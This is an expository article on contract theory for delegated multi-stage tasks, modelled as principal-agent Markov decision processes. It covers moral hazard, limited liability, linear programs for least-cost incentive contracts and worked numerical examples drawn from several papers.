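# Contracts for a delegated multi-stage task, modelled as a stochastic game on a Markov decision process

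## Background: paying for effort that cannot be seen, and planning over many steps

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants a task done and relies on another, the agent, who bears the cost of the work and whose effort the principal cannot observe. Examples include owners and managers, clients and lawyers, and insurers and the people they insure. The principal sees only the result, which depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck, so the agent's pay can depend only on the result. Economists call this difficulty moral hazard, and contract theory studies the payment rules that deal with it.

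Many delegated tasks take several steps, and the result of each step sets the situation in which the next begins. Computer scientists have a standard model for such decisions, the Markov decision process. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) combines the theory of planning for a single decision maker with a one-step contract problem from the 1970s. At every step the principal offers a contract, the agent responds with an action, and the outcome moves the task to its next state. The two parties are then playing a stochastic game.

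### The one-step problem

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, present the one-step problem in the form computer scientists now use. The agent ("he") picks an action a from a finite list. The action costs him c(a) and leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a). At least one action costs nothing, which represents his freedom to refuse effort. The principal ("she") receives a reward rᵖ(o) but never sees the action.

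Before he acts, she offers a contract b, which is a list of payments b(o), one for each possible outcome. Payments run only from her to him and are never negative, a rule known as limited liability. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average amount of money they will get and not about how much it varies. Facing a contract b, the agent takes the action that maximises his expected pay minus his cost:

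Σₒ P(o | a) · b(o) − c(a)

The principal foresees this best reply and chooses b to maximise what she keeps:

Σₒ P(o | a) · [rᵖ(o) − b(o)]

The two payoffs always add up to the expected reward minus the cost of the action. A contract therefore determines both the total to be shared, through the action it leads the agent to choose, and how that total is divided.

When two actions leave the agent equally well off, the convention is that he takes the one the principal prefers. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, adopt this convention in a footnote, as does Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. The principal gains very little from it, because she could usually make the agent strictly prefer that action by paying him a tiny amount more.

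### One linear program for each action

Early work often used calculus to require only that a small change in effort would not help the agent, rather than that he choose his best action. An action can meet this weaker condition without being his best choice, and Mirrlees showed that the shortcut is invalid in general. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) avoids it by fixing an action first and then looking for the best way to induce it. For a broad class of agents, this search is a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard methods can solve.

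With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability the problem becomes simpler still. Suppose the principal wants action a\*. The least-payment contract for a\* solves:

minimise Σₒ P(o | a\*) · b(o)

subject to Σₒ P(o | a\*) · b(o) − c(a\*) ≥ Σₒ P(o | a) · b(o) − c(a) for every other action a, and b(o) ≥ 0 for every outcome o.

The unknowns are the payments, and each line only multiplies them by fixed numbers and adds, so the problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. The inequalities that compare a\* with the agent's other actions are the incentive constraints, and a contract that satisfies them is incentive-compatible for a\*. With n actions, the principal solves n such programs, one for each action. She then subtracts each action's least payment from its expected reward and chooses the action that leaves her the most.

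Some of the programs may have no solution. The principal cannot induce an action if the agent could mix his other actions to produce exactly the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost, a result that Dütting and colleagues credit to Hermalin and Katz. Any payments based on the outcome would give him the same expected pay either way, so he would prefer the mixture.

### A worked example

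The running example of Ivanov and colleagues has two actions and two outcomes, L and R, in every state. In a single state considered on its own, effort costs the agent 0.8 and gives outcome L with probability 0.9, while idling costs nothing and gives L with probability 0.1. Outcome L is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal, and R is worth nothing.

To induce effort, the contract must satisfy one incentive constraint:

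0.9 · b(L) + 0.1 · b(R) − 0.8 ≥ 0.1 · b(L) + 0.9 · b(R)

This reduces to b(L) − b(R) ≥ 1. Only the gap between the two payments affects his choice, so the cheapest non-negative contract pays 1 for L and 0 for R, which costs her 0.9 on average. She pays nothing to induce idling.

| Action induced | Expected reward | Least expected payment | Principal keeps | Agent keeps, after his cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
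| Effort | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Idling | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The principal prefers 0.5 to 0.16, so she pays for effort. The agent keeps 0.1 above his cost, and this surplus is his rent. An idle agent would still get outcome L one time in ten and collect 1 for it, so effort has to leave him at least 0.1 after his cost.

The contract pays only for L because L is the better evidence of effort. L is nine times as likely when the agent works as when he idles, while R is one-ninth as likely. Dütting and colleagues note that when there are only two actions, the best contract that induces effort pays for a single outcome, the one whose probability effort raises by the largest factor. The choice of outcome does not depend on its value to the principal. In larger problems this leads to oddities, such as contracts that pay less for a more valuable outcome.

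The example also shows that paying slightly less than the best contract can greatly reduce her payoff. If she offered 0.99 for L, effort would leave the agent with 0.091 and idling with 0.099, so he would idle and her payoff would fall from 0.5 to about 0.06. An offer of 1.01 makes him strictly prefer effort and costs her only 0.009 more on average. The tie-breaking rule therefore makes little difference when she knows the numbers exactly, but a small error in her estimate of his cost can lose her most of the contract's value.

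### What limited liability does

If payments can be negative, the agent's rent disappears, because the principal can sell him the task. He pays her 0.6 before he starts and then collects the 14/9 himself whenever L occurs. He expects 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0 from working and a loss of about 0.44 from idling, so he works. The principal receives 0.6 for certain, the same as she would get if she could watch him and reimburse his cost.

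Harris and Raviv proved the general version. If the agent is risk-neutral, any contract, even one that depends directly on his action, can be replaced by one that gives him the whole payoff minus k, where k is the amount the principal expected to keep under the original contract. She is no worse off, since she now receives k without risk. The agent can repeat his old action and be as well off as before, or switch to a better one, so observing his action would bring no gain. Holmstrom therefore assumed a risk-averse agent, one who values uncertain pay at less than its average. Giving such an agent the whole payoff exposes him to risk he dislikes, so the principal has to trade off his incentive to work against the risk he bears. In Holmstrom's numerical example, a machine repairman's effort sets the expected time to the next breakdown. His effort under the best contract is half of what it is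 in the solution with observable effort that Holmstrom gives for comparison.

Limited liability is another assumption that makes the problem difficult. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) describes it as playing the same role as risk aversion, since either assumption rules out the trivial solution in which the agent takes over the task. Under the sale above, the agent is 0.6 out of pocket whenever R occurs, besides the cost of his effort, so an agent without money cannot agree to it.

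A much smaller penalty would be enough, though. A contract that pays the agent 0.9 for L and charges him 0.1 for R keeps the gap of 1, still induces effort, and brings him zero on average. An agent with 0.1 to lose would therefore earn no rent in this example. He earns rent in the model because he cannot be charged anything.

The rent also affects when the principal is willing to pay for effort. Suppose L were worth x to her instead of 14/9. Effort raises the chance of L by 0.8 and costs 0.8, so it is worth doing whenever x exceeds 1. But the principal gets 0.9 · (x − 1) if she pays for effort and 0.1 · x if she pays nothing and the agent makes no effort, so she pays only if x is at least 1.125. When x is between 1 and 1.125, the agent makes no effort even though it would be worth its cost.

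### Planning over many steps

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one decision maker who acts repeatedly in a changing situation. At each step, the process is in some state s, and the decision maker picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), which is negative if the action costs more than it brings. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) then gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The horizon is the number of steps, finite or infinite. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

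A policy is a rule that names an action for every state. Its value in a state s is the total discounted reward that the decision maker can expect by following it from s onward. The Q-function is a finer measure. Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s now and acting optimally afterwards. Whoever knows Q knows what to do, since the best action in s is the one with the highest Q(s, a), and that highest number is the optimal value V(s). The Bellman equation ties each state to its successors:

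Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s′) = maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. When the task has a last step, backward induction solves the equation directly. In the final states there are no later rewards, so Q equals the immediate reward and the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward. Backward induction then uses those values to compute Q one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

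The full running example has two steps and three states. The task starts in s₀, moves to s_L after outcome L or s_R after outcome R, and ends after one more action. Every state offers the same effort and idling options as before. If one person does the work and collects the rewards, no contract is needed. With γ = 1, effort is then worth 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 per step and idling about 0.16. This person therefore works in both s_L and s_R, and each state is worth 0.6. In s₀, effort is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and idling about 0.16 + 0.6 = 0.76, so the person works there too. If a principal and an agent split the roles, 1.2 is also the most they could share.

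If s_R is instead a dead end worth nothing, effort in s₀ is worth 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 1.14, and idling is worth only about 0.16 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.22. The advantage of effort at the first step more than doubles, from 0.44 to 0.92, although nothing about the first step itself has changed.

Without a last step, the backward calculation has no starting point. If γ is below 1, one can instead start from any guess for Q, put it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeat with the result. This operation is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the one correct Q.

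### More than one decision maker

A stochastic game extends the MDP to several players. There is still a state, but each player has his own actions and rewards, and the players' actions together determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Shapley introduced such games in 1953 for players who move simultaneously. His proof that an equilibrium exists covered two players with directly opposed interests, and Fink later extended it to any number of players whose interests conflict only in part, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, and only that player moves there. An MDP is the special case in which one player owns every state that offers a choice, as *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* states.

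A delegated task fits this family well. The principal and the agent have partly opposed interests, since every payment benefits the agent at the principal's expense, but both can profit from good work. In each step, the principal makes an offer before the agent acts.

In a multi-stage task, the principal cannot design each step's contract in isolation, because the agent's action affects which state comes next and so which contract he will face. A payment just large enough to induce effort in a single-step task may therefore be too small, or larger than necessary, when later contracts differ from state to state.

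## Writing the delegated task as a principal-agent Markov decision process

Ivanov and colleagues place a one-step contract problem in every state of an MDP and let its outcome determine which state comes next. They call this a principal-agent MDP. It has ten parts:

M = (S, s₀, A, B, O, P, R, Rᵖ, T, γ)

S is the set of states, and the task starts in s₀. A is the set of the agent's actions, and O is the set of outcomes. B is the set of contracts the principal may offer, and this set is infinite even when the other sets are small.

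Two probability rules connect these parts. The outcome function P(o | s, a) gives the chance of outcome o when the agent takes action a in state s. The transition function T(s′ | s, o) gives the chance that state s′ comes next after outcome o. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the action affects the next state only through the outcome:

chance of s′ after action a in s = Σₒ P(o | s, a) · T(s′ | s, o)

Once the principal has seen the outcome, the next state therefore tells her nothing more about what the agent did.

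The two reward functions are:

agent: R(s, a, b, o) = r(s, a) + b(o)

principal: Rᵖ(s, b, o) = rᵖ(s, o) − b(o)

The term r(s, a) is usually the negative of the agent's effort cost. The principal's reward does not depend directly on the action, since she could otherwise infer the action from her own reward. Both players have the same discount factor γ. They also know all ten parts of the model and agree on the probabilities, so only the action is hidden from the principal. If each action always led to its own distinct outcome, she could infer the action from the outcome and in effect pay for actions.

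### One time step

Each step runs in a fixed order:

1. Both parties see the state s.
2. The principal offers a contract b.
3. The agent sees the offer and takes an action a.
4. Chance draws an outcome o from P(o | s, a), and both parties see it.
5. The principal collects rᵖ(s, o) and pays the agent b(o).
6. Chance draws the next state from T(s′ | s, o), or the task ends.

The principal's policy ρ assigns a contract to each state. The agent's policy π assigns an action to each pair of a state and a contract. It covers even contracts the principal never offers, because she chooses her offer by comparing how the agent would respond to each one. Each player maximises the expected sum of their own discounted rewards over the whole task.

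Both policies depend only on the current state, not on how the task reached it. When the task has a last step, the best contract in a given state can still depend on how many steps remain. Ivanov and colleagues therefore assume that each state belongs to a single time step. This loses no generality, since a modeller can make a separate copy of a state for each time step.

### The running example in full

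Written out in this form, the three-state example is as follows. Ivanov and colleagues call the two actions "noisy-left" and "noisy-right".

| Part | Running example |
|---|---|
| States | s₀ (the start), s_L, s_R |
| Actions | Effort, idling |
| Outcomes | L, R |
| Contracts | Every pair of non-negative payments b(L), b(R) |
| Outcome function | In every state, effort gives L with probability 0.9 and idling gives L with probability 0.1; otherwise the outcome is R |
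| Agent's own reward | −0.8 for effort, 0 for idling |
| Principal's reward before pay | 14/9 for L, 0 for R |
| Transitions | From s₀, L leads to s_L and R leads to s_R, both with certainty; from s_L and s_R, the task ends |
| Discount factor | 1 |

Suppose the principal offers to pay 1 for outcome L and nothing for outcome R in every state, and the agent always works. In s₀ his effort costs him 0.8, but he is unlucky and the outcome is R. The principal receives nothing and pays nothing, and the task moves to s_R. The agent works again, and this time the outcome is L, so the principal receives 14/9 and pays him 1. Over the two steps she gains about 0.56, while he loses 0.6 because his effort cost him 1.6 in total.

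The principal cannot tell from this record whether the agent worked at the start. An agent who works twice produces R and then L with probability 0.09, and one who idles first and then works does so with probability 0.81. The record is nine times as likely if he idled first, but in this case it would be wrong to conclude that he did.

### Outcomes and next states

Some models have no separate list of outcomes. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) make pay depend on the current state and the next one. Writing the running example this way requires two extra end states, one reached by L and one by R. Without them, pay would be the same after a good last step as after a bad one, so the principal could not pay for effort there.

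Ivanov and colleagues describe the difference between their model and that of Wu and colleagues as notational, and either model is easy to translate into the other. A next-state model is a principal-agent MDP in which the outcome is the next state. To translate in the other direction, the modeller records the outcome as part of the next state, which multiplies the number of states by at most the number of outcomes. Pay could then also vary with the rest of the next state, but a risk-neutral principal gains nothing from this, because the rest provides no further evidence about the action.

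The translation requires the modeller to record the outcome. If two results lead to the same next state and nobody records which one occurred, no contract can pay differently for them.

Wu and colleagues also let the principal see the agent's action at the end of each step, after she has paid, so that step's payment cannot depend on it. The contracts they allow do not use the action in later steps either. Seeing the action does help a principal who is still learning how the task works.

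### When she makes her offers, and whether he can leave

In Ivanov and colleagues' game, the principal makes a new offer at every step. In Wu and colleagues' model, she announces a contract for every state and step at the start, before the agent plans his actions. Bollini and colleagues' principal commits in advance to a rule that can use the whole history, and she attaches a recommended action to each offer. The history includes her recommendations but not the agent's actions, which she never sees.

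An early announcement changes the result only if the principal sticks to it when she would rather do something else. Wu and colleagues compute their contracts backwards from the last step, choosing each contract to be the best from that step on. Bollini and colleagues therefore group this solution with that of Ivanov and colleagues as an equilibrium without threats. They also show that a principal who can commit may do better.

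None of these three models gives the agent an explicit right to leave, but he usually has a free action instead. Bollini and colleagues assume that he has one in every state, so he can always secure at least zero, since payments are never negative. Refusing effort still differs from leaving, because an agent who idles in s₀ goes on to s_L or s_R and can earn his rent there, whereas one who left would give it up.

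If some state offered only costly actions, the ten parts above would let the principal pay zero there and leave the agent working at a loss. The modeller would have to add an option for the agent to leave. *Optimal Contract for Machine Repair and Maintenance*, by Tian, Sun and Duenyas, lets the agent quit at any moment, so his expected future payoff must always be at least what he would get by quitting. The principal can also dismiss him, and may use a random draw to decide whether to do so.

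### An earlier model with borrowing and saving

Researchers in operations management combined contracts with MDPs more than twenty years before the recent work in computer science. In *Performance-Based Incentives in a Dynamic Principal-Agent Model* (2000), Plambeck and Zenios model an agent who controls an MDP over a finite number of periods and a principal who pays him according to the state transitions she observes. Their example is a machine that is either working or broken. As Tian and colleagues describe it, a manager chooses high or low effort only when the machine is broken, and this effort, which is hidden from the principal, determines the chance that the machine runs in the next period.

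Economists considered such models intractable. Plambeck and Zenios made theirs tractable by restricting the agent's preferences and finances while leaving the MDP general. Their agent is risk-averse. His utility is summed over periods and is exponential in money, so his attitude to a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. He can borrow and save at the same interest rate, and he is not protected by limited liability.

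A principal who employs a risk-averse agent normally has to keep track of the agent's past results. After the agent has a very good month, it is cheaper to spread the reward over several later months than to pay it all at once, so his pay in those months depends on old results. An agent with a bank account can spread the reward himself. If he also has exponential utility, his accumulated savings or debts don't change his response to the next contract. The principal then needs to know only the current state and date. Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom found something similar in 1990. As *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Hidden Income and Hidden Actions* summarises their result, if both parties have equal access to credit, they can carry out the best long-term contract as a series of short-term ones.

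Plambeck and Zenios proved that under their assumptions a dynamic-programming recursion gives an optimal payment scheme, and that this scheme has no memory. In outline, the principal first finds w(s, a), the least she can expect to pay in state s if the agent is to accept the contract and choose action a. She then works backwards from the last period:

V(s) = maxₐ [expected reward − w(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′)]

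This is the Bellman equation with the cost of inducing an action in place of the cost of taking it.

Suppose that in the running example the agent's utility is −e⁻ˣ, where x is his total earnings minus the cost of effort, and that the principal may charge him as well as pay him. The cheapest contract that induces effort in a final state then pays him about 0.97 for L and charges him about 0.07 for R. It costs her 0.86 on average, of which 0.80 covers his effort and 0.06 compensates him for the risk, and she keeps about 0.54. He values this contract exactly as much as not taking part, so he has no reason to prefer s_L to s_R, and the same contract is best in s₀ too. Over the whole task she keeps about 1.07.

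The charge for R is the weak point. Tian and colleagues object that after a long run of bad luck the agent may have to borrow heavily against future income and face a future with negative value to him. They expect a real contractor to quit instead. They add that the memoryless result depends on the borrowing and saving rates being exactly equal. In their own model of a machine that needs attention whether it is running or down, they restore limited liability. The principal then has to keep track of how much future pay she owes the agent, and the best contract can become much more complicated.

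The earlier framework gives usable pay rules where its assumptions are acceptable. *Incentive Efficient Control of a Make-to-Stock Production System* applies it to a factory whose owner bears the cost of unsold stock and late orders. She can see the inventory rise but not how fast the manager runs production. The best scheme combines a piece rate with penalties for inventory, and both change with the inventory level.

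### When only the agent sees the state

In all of these models, both parties see the state. *A Dynamic Principal-Agent Model with Hidden Information* (Zhang and Zenios, 2008) reverses the arrangement, so that only the agent sees the state but both parties see his action. For example, a doctor knows how ill the patient is, while the insurer knows only which treatment the doctor gave. In each period, the agent sees the state, takes an action and bears its cost. The principal then receives her reward and pays him based on public information, and the state changes.

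The problem disappears if the principal can infer the state from her reward, so Zhang and Zenios assume she cannot. In one case they consider, the reward is something like the patient's well-being, which matters to the insurer but which nobody can measure or verify.

Zhang and Zenios prove that the principal loses nothing by using only contracts in which the agent reports the state in each period and his action and pay depend on his reports. Each report gives him a different combination of current pay and future prospects, and the principal designs these combinations so that he does best by reporting honestly. The more obvious contract, which pays for treatments, is generally not optimal even in its best form.

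Hidden states make the backward calculation harder. The rest of the contract is worth one amount to the agent if the patient is recovering and another if the patient is getting worse, and the principal does not know which, so a single continuation value is not enough. Zhang and Zenios use a list of values, one for each possible state, and calculate the most that the principal can get for each list she might promise. Their agent may also quit at the start of any period, after seeing the state.

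*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) has a more general model in which each party sees something the other does not. The principal commits to a plan, asks the agent for his information and sends him signals about hers. Then both act.

### Rewards at the end, and what progress reports are worth

The principal in the running example can earn something at each step, but in many projects only the finished product has value. The modeller represents such a project by setting rᵖ(s, o) to zero at every step but the last. The principal then pays for early work only if it leads to a better later state. In the running example, s_L and s_R are worth the same to her, so she would offer no pay in s₀ if L brought her nothing there.

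Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, study a two-stage project of this type and ask how much the principal gains from seeing how it stands halfway. The agent takes an initial action, which leads to an intermediate state, and then a final action, which leads to an outcome. The principal sees the intermediate state and the outcome but neither of the actions. A standard contract pays only for the outcome, and Zhang and Fang compare it with two alternatives:

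- A **pay-halfway contract** also makes a non-negative payment for each intermediate state reached.
- A **terminate-halfway contract** pays only for the outcome but lists intermediate states in which the project stops at once. Neither side then receives anything, and the agent still bears the cost of his initial action.

In the paper's example of a pay-halfway contract, a teacher gains 5 if a student completes a program. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 0.9 chance of passing a mid-term presentation. Without it, the student always fails the presentation. After a pass, the program is certain to succeed. After a fail, it succeeds with probability 0.1, or 0.8 if the student makes a further effort that costs 2. The best standard contract pays about 2.22 for success and leaves the teacher about 2.53 on average. Paying 2 for a pass and 0.1 for success leaves her 2.66. Without the 0.1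 payment, the student would still be just willing to make the early effort, and the teacher would keep 2.75.

The gain comes from making neglect less attractive. Under the standard contract, a student who does no work still has a one-in-ten chance of collecting the full 2.22. The other contract ties most of the pay to passing the presentation, which a student cannot do without preparing.

In their example of a terminate-halfway contract, an employer gains 10 from a completed task. If the worker spends 8 on early effort, his interim evaluation is good with probability 0.99, and success is then certain. If he does not, the evaluation is bad, but he can still rescue the task with probability 0.6 by spending 4. Under the best standard contract, which pays 8, he skips the early effort and relies on the rescue, and the employer keeps 1.2 on average. If she pays 8.2 and stops the task after a bad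 evaluation, he makes the early effort and she keeps about 1.8 on average.

Zhang and Fang then consider three special cases that differ in what the intermediate state reveals. In the table, S is the number of intermediate states, N₁ the number of initial actions and N₂ the number of final actions in each state.

| Special case | What the intermediate state reveals | Largest gain from paying halfway | Largest gain from terminating halfway |
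|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome can follow only one intermediate state | Nothing that the outcome does not reveal | None | None |
| There is only one initial action, and chance picks the state | How promising the rest of the project is | None | Profit multiplied by a factor of order S · N₂ |
| Each initial action leads to one state with certainty | The initial action, and how promising the rest is | Profit multiplied by a factor of order N₁ · N₂ | Profit multiplied by a factor of order N₁ · N₂ |

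These factors describe the most extreme cases. Zhang and Fang reach the factor for paying halfway with a project designed so that costs grow exponentially from one action to the next. In the two examples above, the teacher's profit rises by about 5% and the employer's by about 50%. Neither type of contract is always better than the other.

Both types are also narrower than the contracts in a principal-agent MDP, because they pay the same for a final outcome whichever intermediate state came before it. A principal who can write a separate contract for each state, and who keeps to it, can do at least as well as with either type, provided that no outcome harms her. For example, the employer could let the task continue after a bad evaluation but pay nothing for it. The worker would have the same reason to work early, and the employer would keep the one-in-ten chance that the task succeeds anyway.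 The lack of any gain from paying halfway in the second row of the table is therefore due to a restriction on the contract. A principal who adjusted the final pay to the intermediate state could still benefit from the information.

### A machine to maintain

Suppose a factory owner hires a contractor to look after a machine. A time step is one week, and the machine is either running or broken when the week begins. The contractor can work, at a cost of 1, or idle for free. The outcome is whether the machine runs at the start of the next week, which is worth 30 to the owner. Considered as a one-week job with made-up probabilities, the task looks like this:

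| State | Chance it runs next week if he works | Chance if he idles | Least payment for "running" that induces work | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Broken | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2 |

Each payment is the cost of effort divided by the amount by which effort raises the chance of "running". Both payments are worth making at these numbers, although most of the 4.5 is rent. The effort costs the contractor the same in both cases, but maintenance is more expensive to induce because a running machine will probably keep running even if he neglects it.

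A longer list of outcomes could cut this cost sharply. Suppose a quick inspection is also possible, which a maintained machine passes with probability 0.9 and a neglected one with probability 0.1. Paying 1.25 for a pass is enough to induce maintenance and costs the owner 1.125 on average. The inspection earns her nothing, so a modeller who lists only results that bring in money will leave it out. It is also missing from a model whose only states are "running" and "broken" and in which pay depends on the next state.

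States can also be too broad. Suppose some running machines are sound, with the probabilities in the table. Others are worn, and keep running with probability 0.8 if the contractor works and 0.4 if he does not. A payment of only 2.5 is enough to make him work on a worn machine. If the model has a single "running" state, the owner must choose one payment for both types. Paying 5 costs her an average of 4 a week for a worn machine, when 2 would be enough, while paying 2.5 does not get a sound machine maintained. The contractor can probably see how worn the machine is, so the owner has a hidden-state problem like that of Zhang and Zenios, which her model omits. The chance of a breakdown also depends on the time since the last service, so "running" and "broken" no longer form a Markov process.

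In the running example, s_L and s_R have the same actions, costs and rewards, but keeping them separate matters because it lets the principal make the second contract depend on the first outcome. Without that dependence, second-step pay could not give the agent a reason to work in s₀. Merging the two states into a single second step would remove it, although the total that the two parties could share would stay at 1.2.

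## The two decision problems inside the game

To choose a contract for s₀, the principal has to predict the agent's response, which depends on the contracts the agent expects in s_L and s_R. Neither player can plan without some assumption about the other's policy. But if one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP, as Ivanov and colleagues observe, and standard methods can solve it.

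### The agent's problem

When the principal's policy ρ is fixed, the agent faces an MDP whose states are pairs (s, b) of a task state s and a contract b, because he responds to both. When the task moves to s′, his next pair is (s′, ρ(s′)), because ρ determines the next contract.

The current contract b can be any contract, but later contracts always come from ρ, so an unexpected offer now doesn't change what the agent expects later. There are infinitely many pairs (s, b), but after the current step the agent can reach only one pair for each state of the task.

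Let U(s) be the total the agent expects from state s onward if the principal offers ρ(s) there and he responds as well as he can. His Q-function is then:

Q((s, b), a) = Σₒ P(o | s, a) · b(o) + r(s, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | s, a) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, o) · U(s′)

The current contract affects only the first term, which is his expected pay for this step. Ivanov and colleagues call the rest the truncated Q-function:

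Q̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | s, a) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, o) · U(s′)

The truncated function Q̄ has one number for each state and action, whereas the full Q-function has a value for every possible contract. In the running example, six numbers are enough to predict the agent's response to any offer in any state. Q̄ also satisfies its own Bellman equation, so the principal can compute it, or estimate it from data, without listing contracts.

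An endless two-state task from the same paper shows how much later contracts matter. In state s₁, effort costs 1 and moves the task to s₂ with probability 0.9, while idling costs nothing and moves it there with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9. If the principal pays nothing in later steps, an offer of 1.25 for reaching s₂ is just enough to make the agent work in s₁. If she will instead repeat that offer every time the task returns to s₁, and pay nothing in s₂, the agent has a reason to stay in s₁, where he can collect 1.25 one time in ten without working. Effort would probably move him out of that state. His truncated Q-values in s₁ change from 0 for idling and −1 for effort to about 0.72 and −0.60. The gap grows from 1 to 1.32, so the payment needed for effort rises from 1.25 to about 1.65.

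### The principal's problem

Now fix the agent's policy π instead. The principal's MDP has the same states as the task, and her actions are contracts. If she offers b in state s, the agent responds with π(s, b), which gives:

expected reward = Σₒ P(o | s, π(s, b)) · [rᵖ(s, o) − b(o)]

chance of s′ = Σₒ P(o | s, π(s, b)) · T(s′ | s, o)

The agent no longer appears as a player. His responses are part of the rules of her environment, just like the chance moves.

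This is convenient, but it can mislead her, because π stays fixed when she changes her later contracts. In the two-state task, suppose π is the agent's best response to a principal who never pays. Under π, he will work in s₁ for 1.25 on every visit, so she may plan to offer that every time. Once he understands her new plan, he will idle. In equilibrium, each policy has to be optimal against the other.

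The principal has infinitely many contracts to choose from and cannot try them one by one. She can, however, group them by the action they induce. Ivanov and colleagues define the contractual Q-function q(s, a) as the most she can expect from state s onward if her current contract leads the agent to choose a:

q(s, a) = the maximum, over all contracts b with π(s, b) = a, of her expected total after offering b in s

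All contracts in a group lead to the same action, and therefore to the same probabilities of outcomes and next states. They differ only in what they pay, so the best one has the lowest expected payment.

### The linear program with a future

To find that contract for an action a\*, the principal solves:

minimise Σₒ P(o | s, a\*) · b(o)

subject to Σₒ P(o | s, a\*) · b(o) + Q̄(s, a\*) ≥ Σₒ P(o | s, a) · b(o) + Q̄(s, a) for every other action a, and b(o) ≥ 0 for every outcome o.

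The only difference from the one-step program is that Q̄(s, a) replaces −c(a). Given ρ, these are fixed numbers, so the program is still linear. With b\* as its solution, the principal's value for inducing a\* is:

q(s, a\*) = Σₒ P(o | s, a\*) · [rᵖ(s, o) − b\*(o) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, o) · V(s′)], where V(s′) = maxₐ q(s′, a)

Wu and colleagues write the same program for contracts that pay by the next state, as do Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*. In their version, the constraints add the payment for reaching s′ to the agent's continuation value in s′. The rent he expects in s′ therefore works like a payment already promised for getting there, and the principal only has to pay the rest of the incentive.

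Rent from later stages can change how much the principal must pay to induce an action, but not whether the action can be induced. The one-step test still applies, so an action cannot be induced if a mixture of other actions gives the same outcome probabilities at a lower cost to the agent. That mixture also leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, so the agent gets the same continuation value and prefers the mixture because it costs him less.

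The constraints compare only single actions in the current state, but they also cover plans to shirk at several steps. This is because U(s′) is already the agent's value from doing whatever is best for him from s′ onward, and it depends only on s′, not on how he got there. Bollini and colleagues, whose principal may use the whole history, instead track both the agent's value from following her recommendations and his value from deviating as profitably as he can. She cannot see a deviation, so her later offers continue as if he had obeyed. Their policy is incentive-compatible if deviating is never worth more, and the two values are then equal.

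The principal needs to solve one linear program for each pair of a state and an action. In a task with a last step, she can solve them in order, starting from the end, and the total computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the task. A more direct method would be to list every plan of action for the whole task, find the contracts that induce each plan, and choose the best, but Wu and colleagues point out that there are exponentially many plans. A task with 20 states and two actions has more than a million plans, compared with 40 state-action pairs.

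### Rent later instead of pay now

In s₀ of the running example, let d be the amount by which the agent values s_L above s_R, so d = U(s_L) − U(s_R). Effort raises the chance of outcome L by 0.8. It therefore raises his expected pay by 0.8 · [b(L) − b(R)] and his expected continuation value by 0.8 · d, and it costs him 0.8. He works if:

b(L) − b(R) ≥ 1 − d

If d is at most 1, the cheapest contract pays 1 − d for L and nothing for R. In the running example, the principal pays 1 for L in both final states. Each state is then worth 0.1 to the agent, so d is zero and the payment for L in s₀ is also 1.

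Doubling the stakes in s_L makes d nonzero. Effort there now costs 1.6, and outcome L is worth 28/9 to the principal. She has to pay 2 for L in that state, and the agent's rent is 0.2.

| | Running example | Stakes doubled in s_L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's value in s_L | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Agent's value in s_R | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Truncated Q in s₀ for effort | −0.7 | −0.61 |
| Truncated Q in s₀ for idling | 0.1 | 0.11 |
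| Payment for L in s₀ that induces effort | 1 | 0.9 |
| Contractual Q in s₀ for effort | 1 | 1.54 |
| Contractual Q in s₀ for idling | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Agent's value in s₀ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent earns twice as much rent in s_L as before, but he is no better off over the whole task because the principal offsets the extra rent by paying him less in s₀. If she had ignored the future and paid 1 for L in s₀, his expected total would have been 0.29 and she would have kept 1.45.

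In general, the contract that pays 1 − d leaves the agent indifferent in s₀ between working and idling, so his total equals what he would get by idling:

0.1 · [1 − d + U(s_L)] + 0.9 · U(s_R) = 0.1 + U(s_R)

The agent's value in s₀ doesn't depend on his value in s_L, because the principal offsets a more generous contract in s_L by reducing the earlier payment. A more generous contract in s_R raises his value in s₀, because it makes idling in s₀ more attractive.

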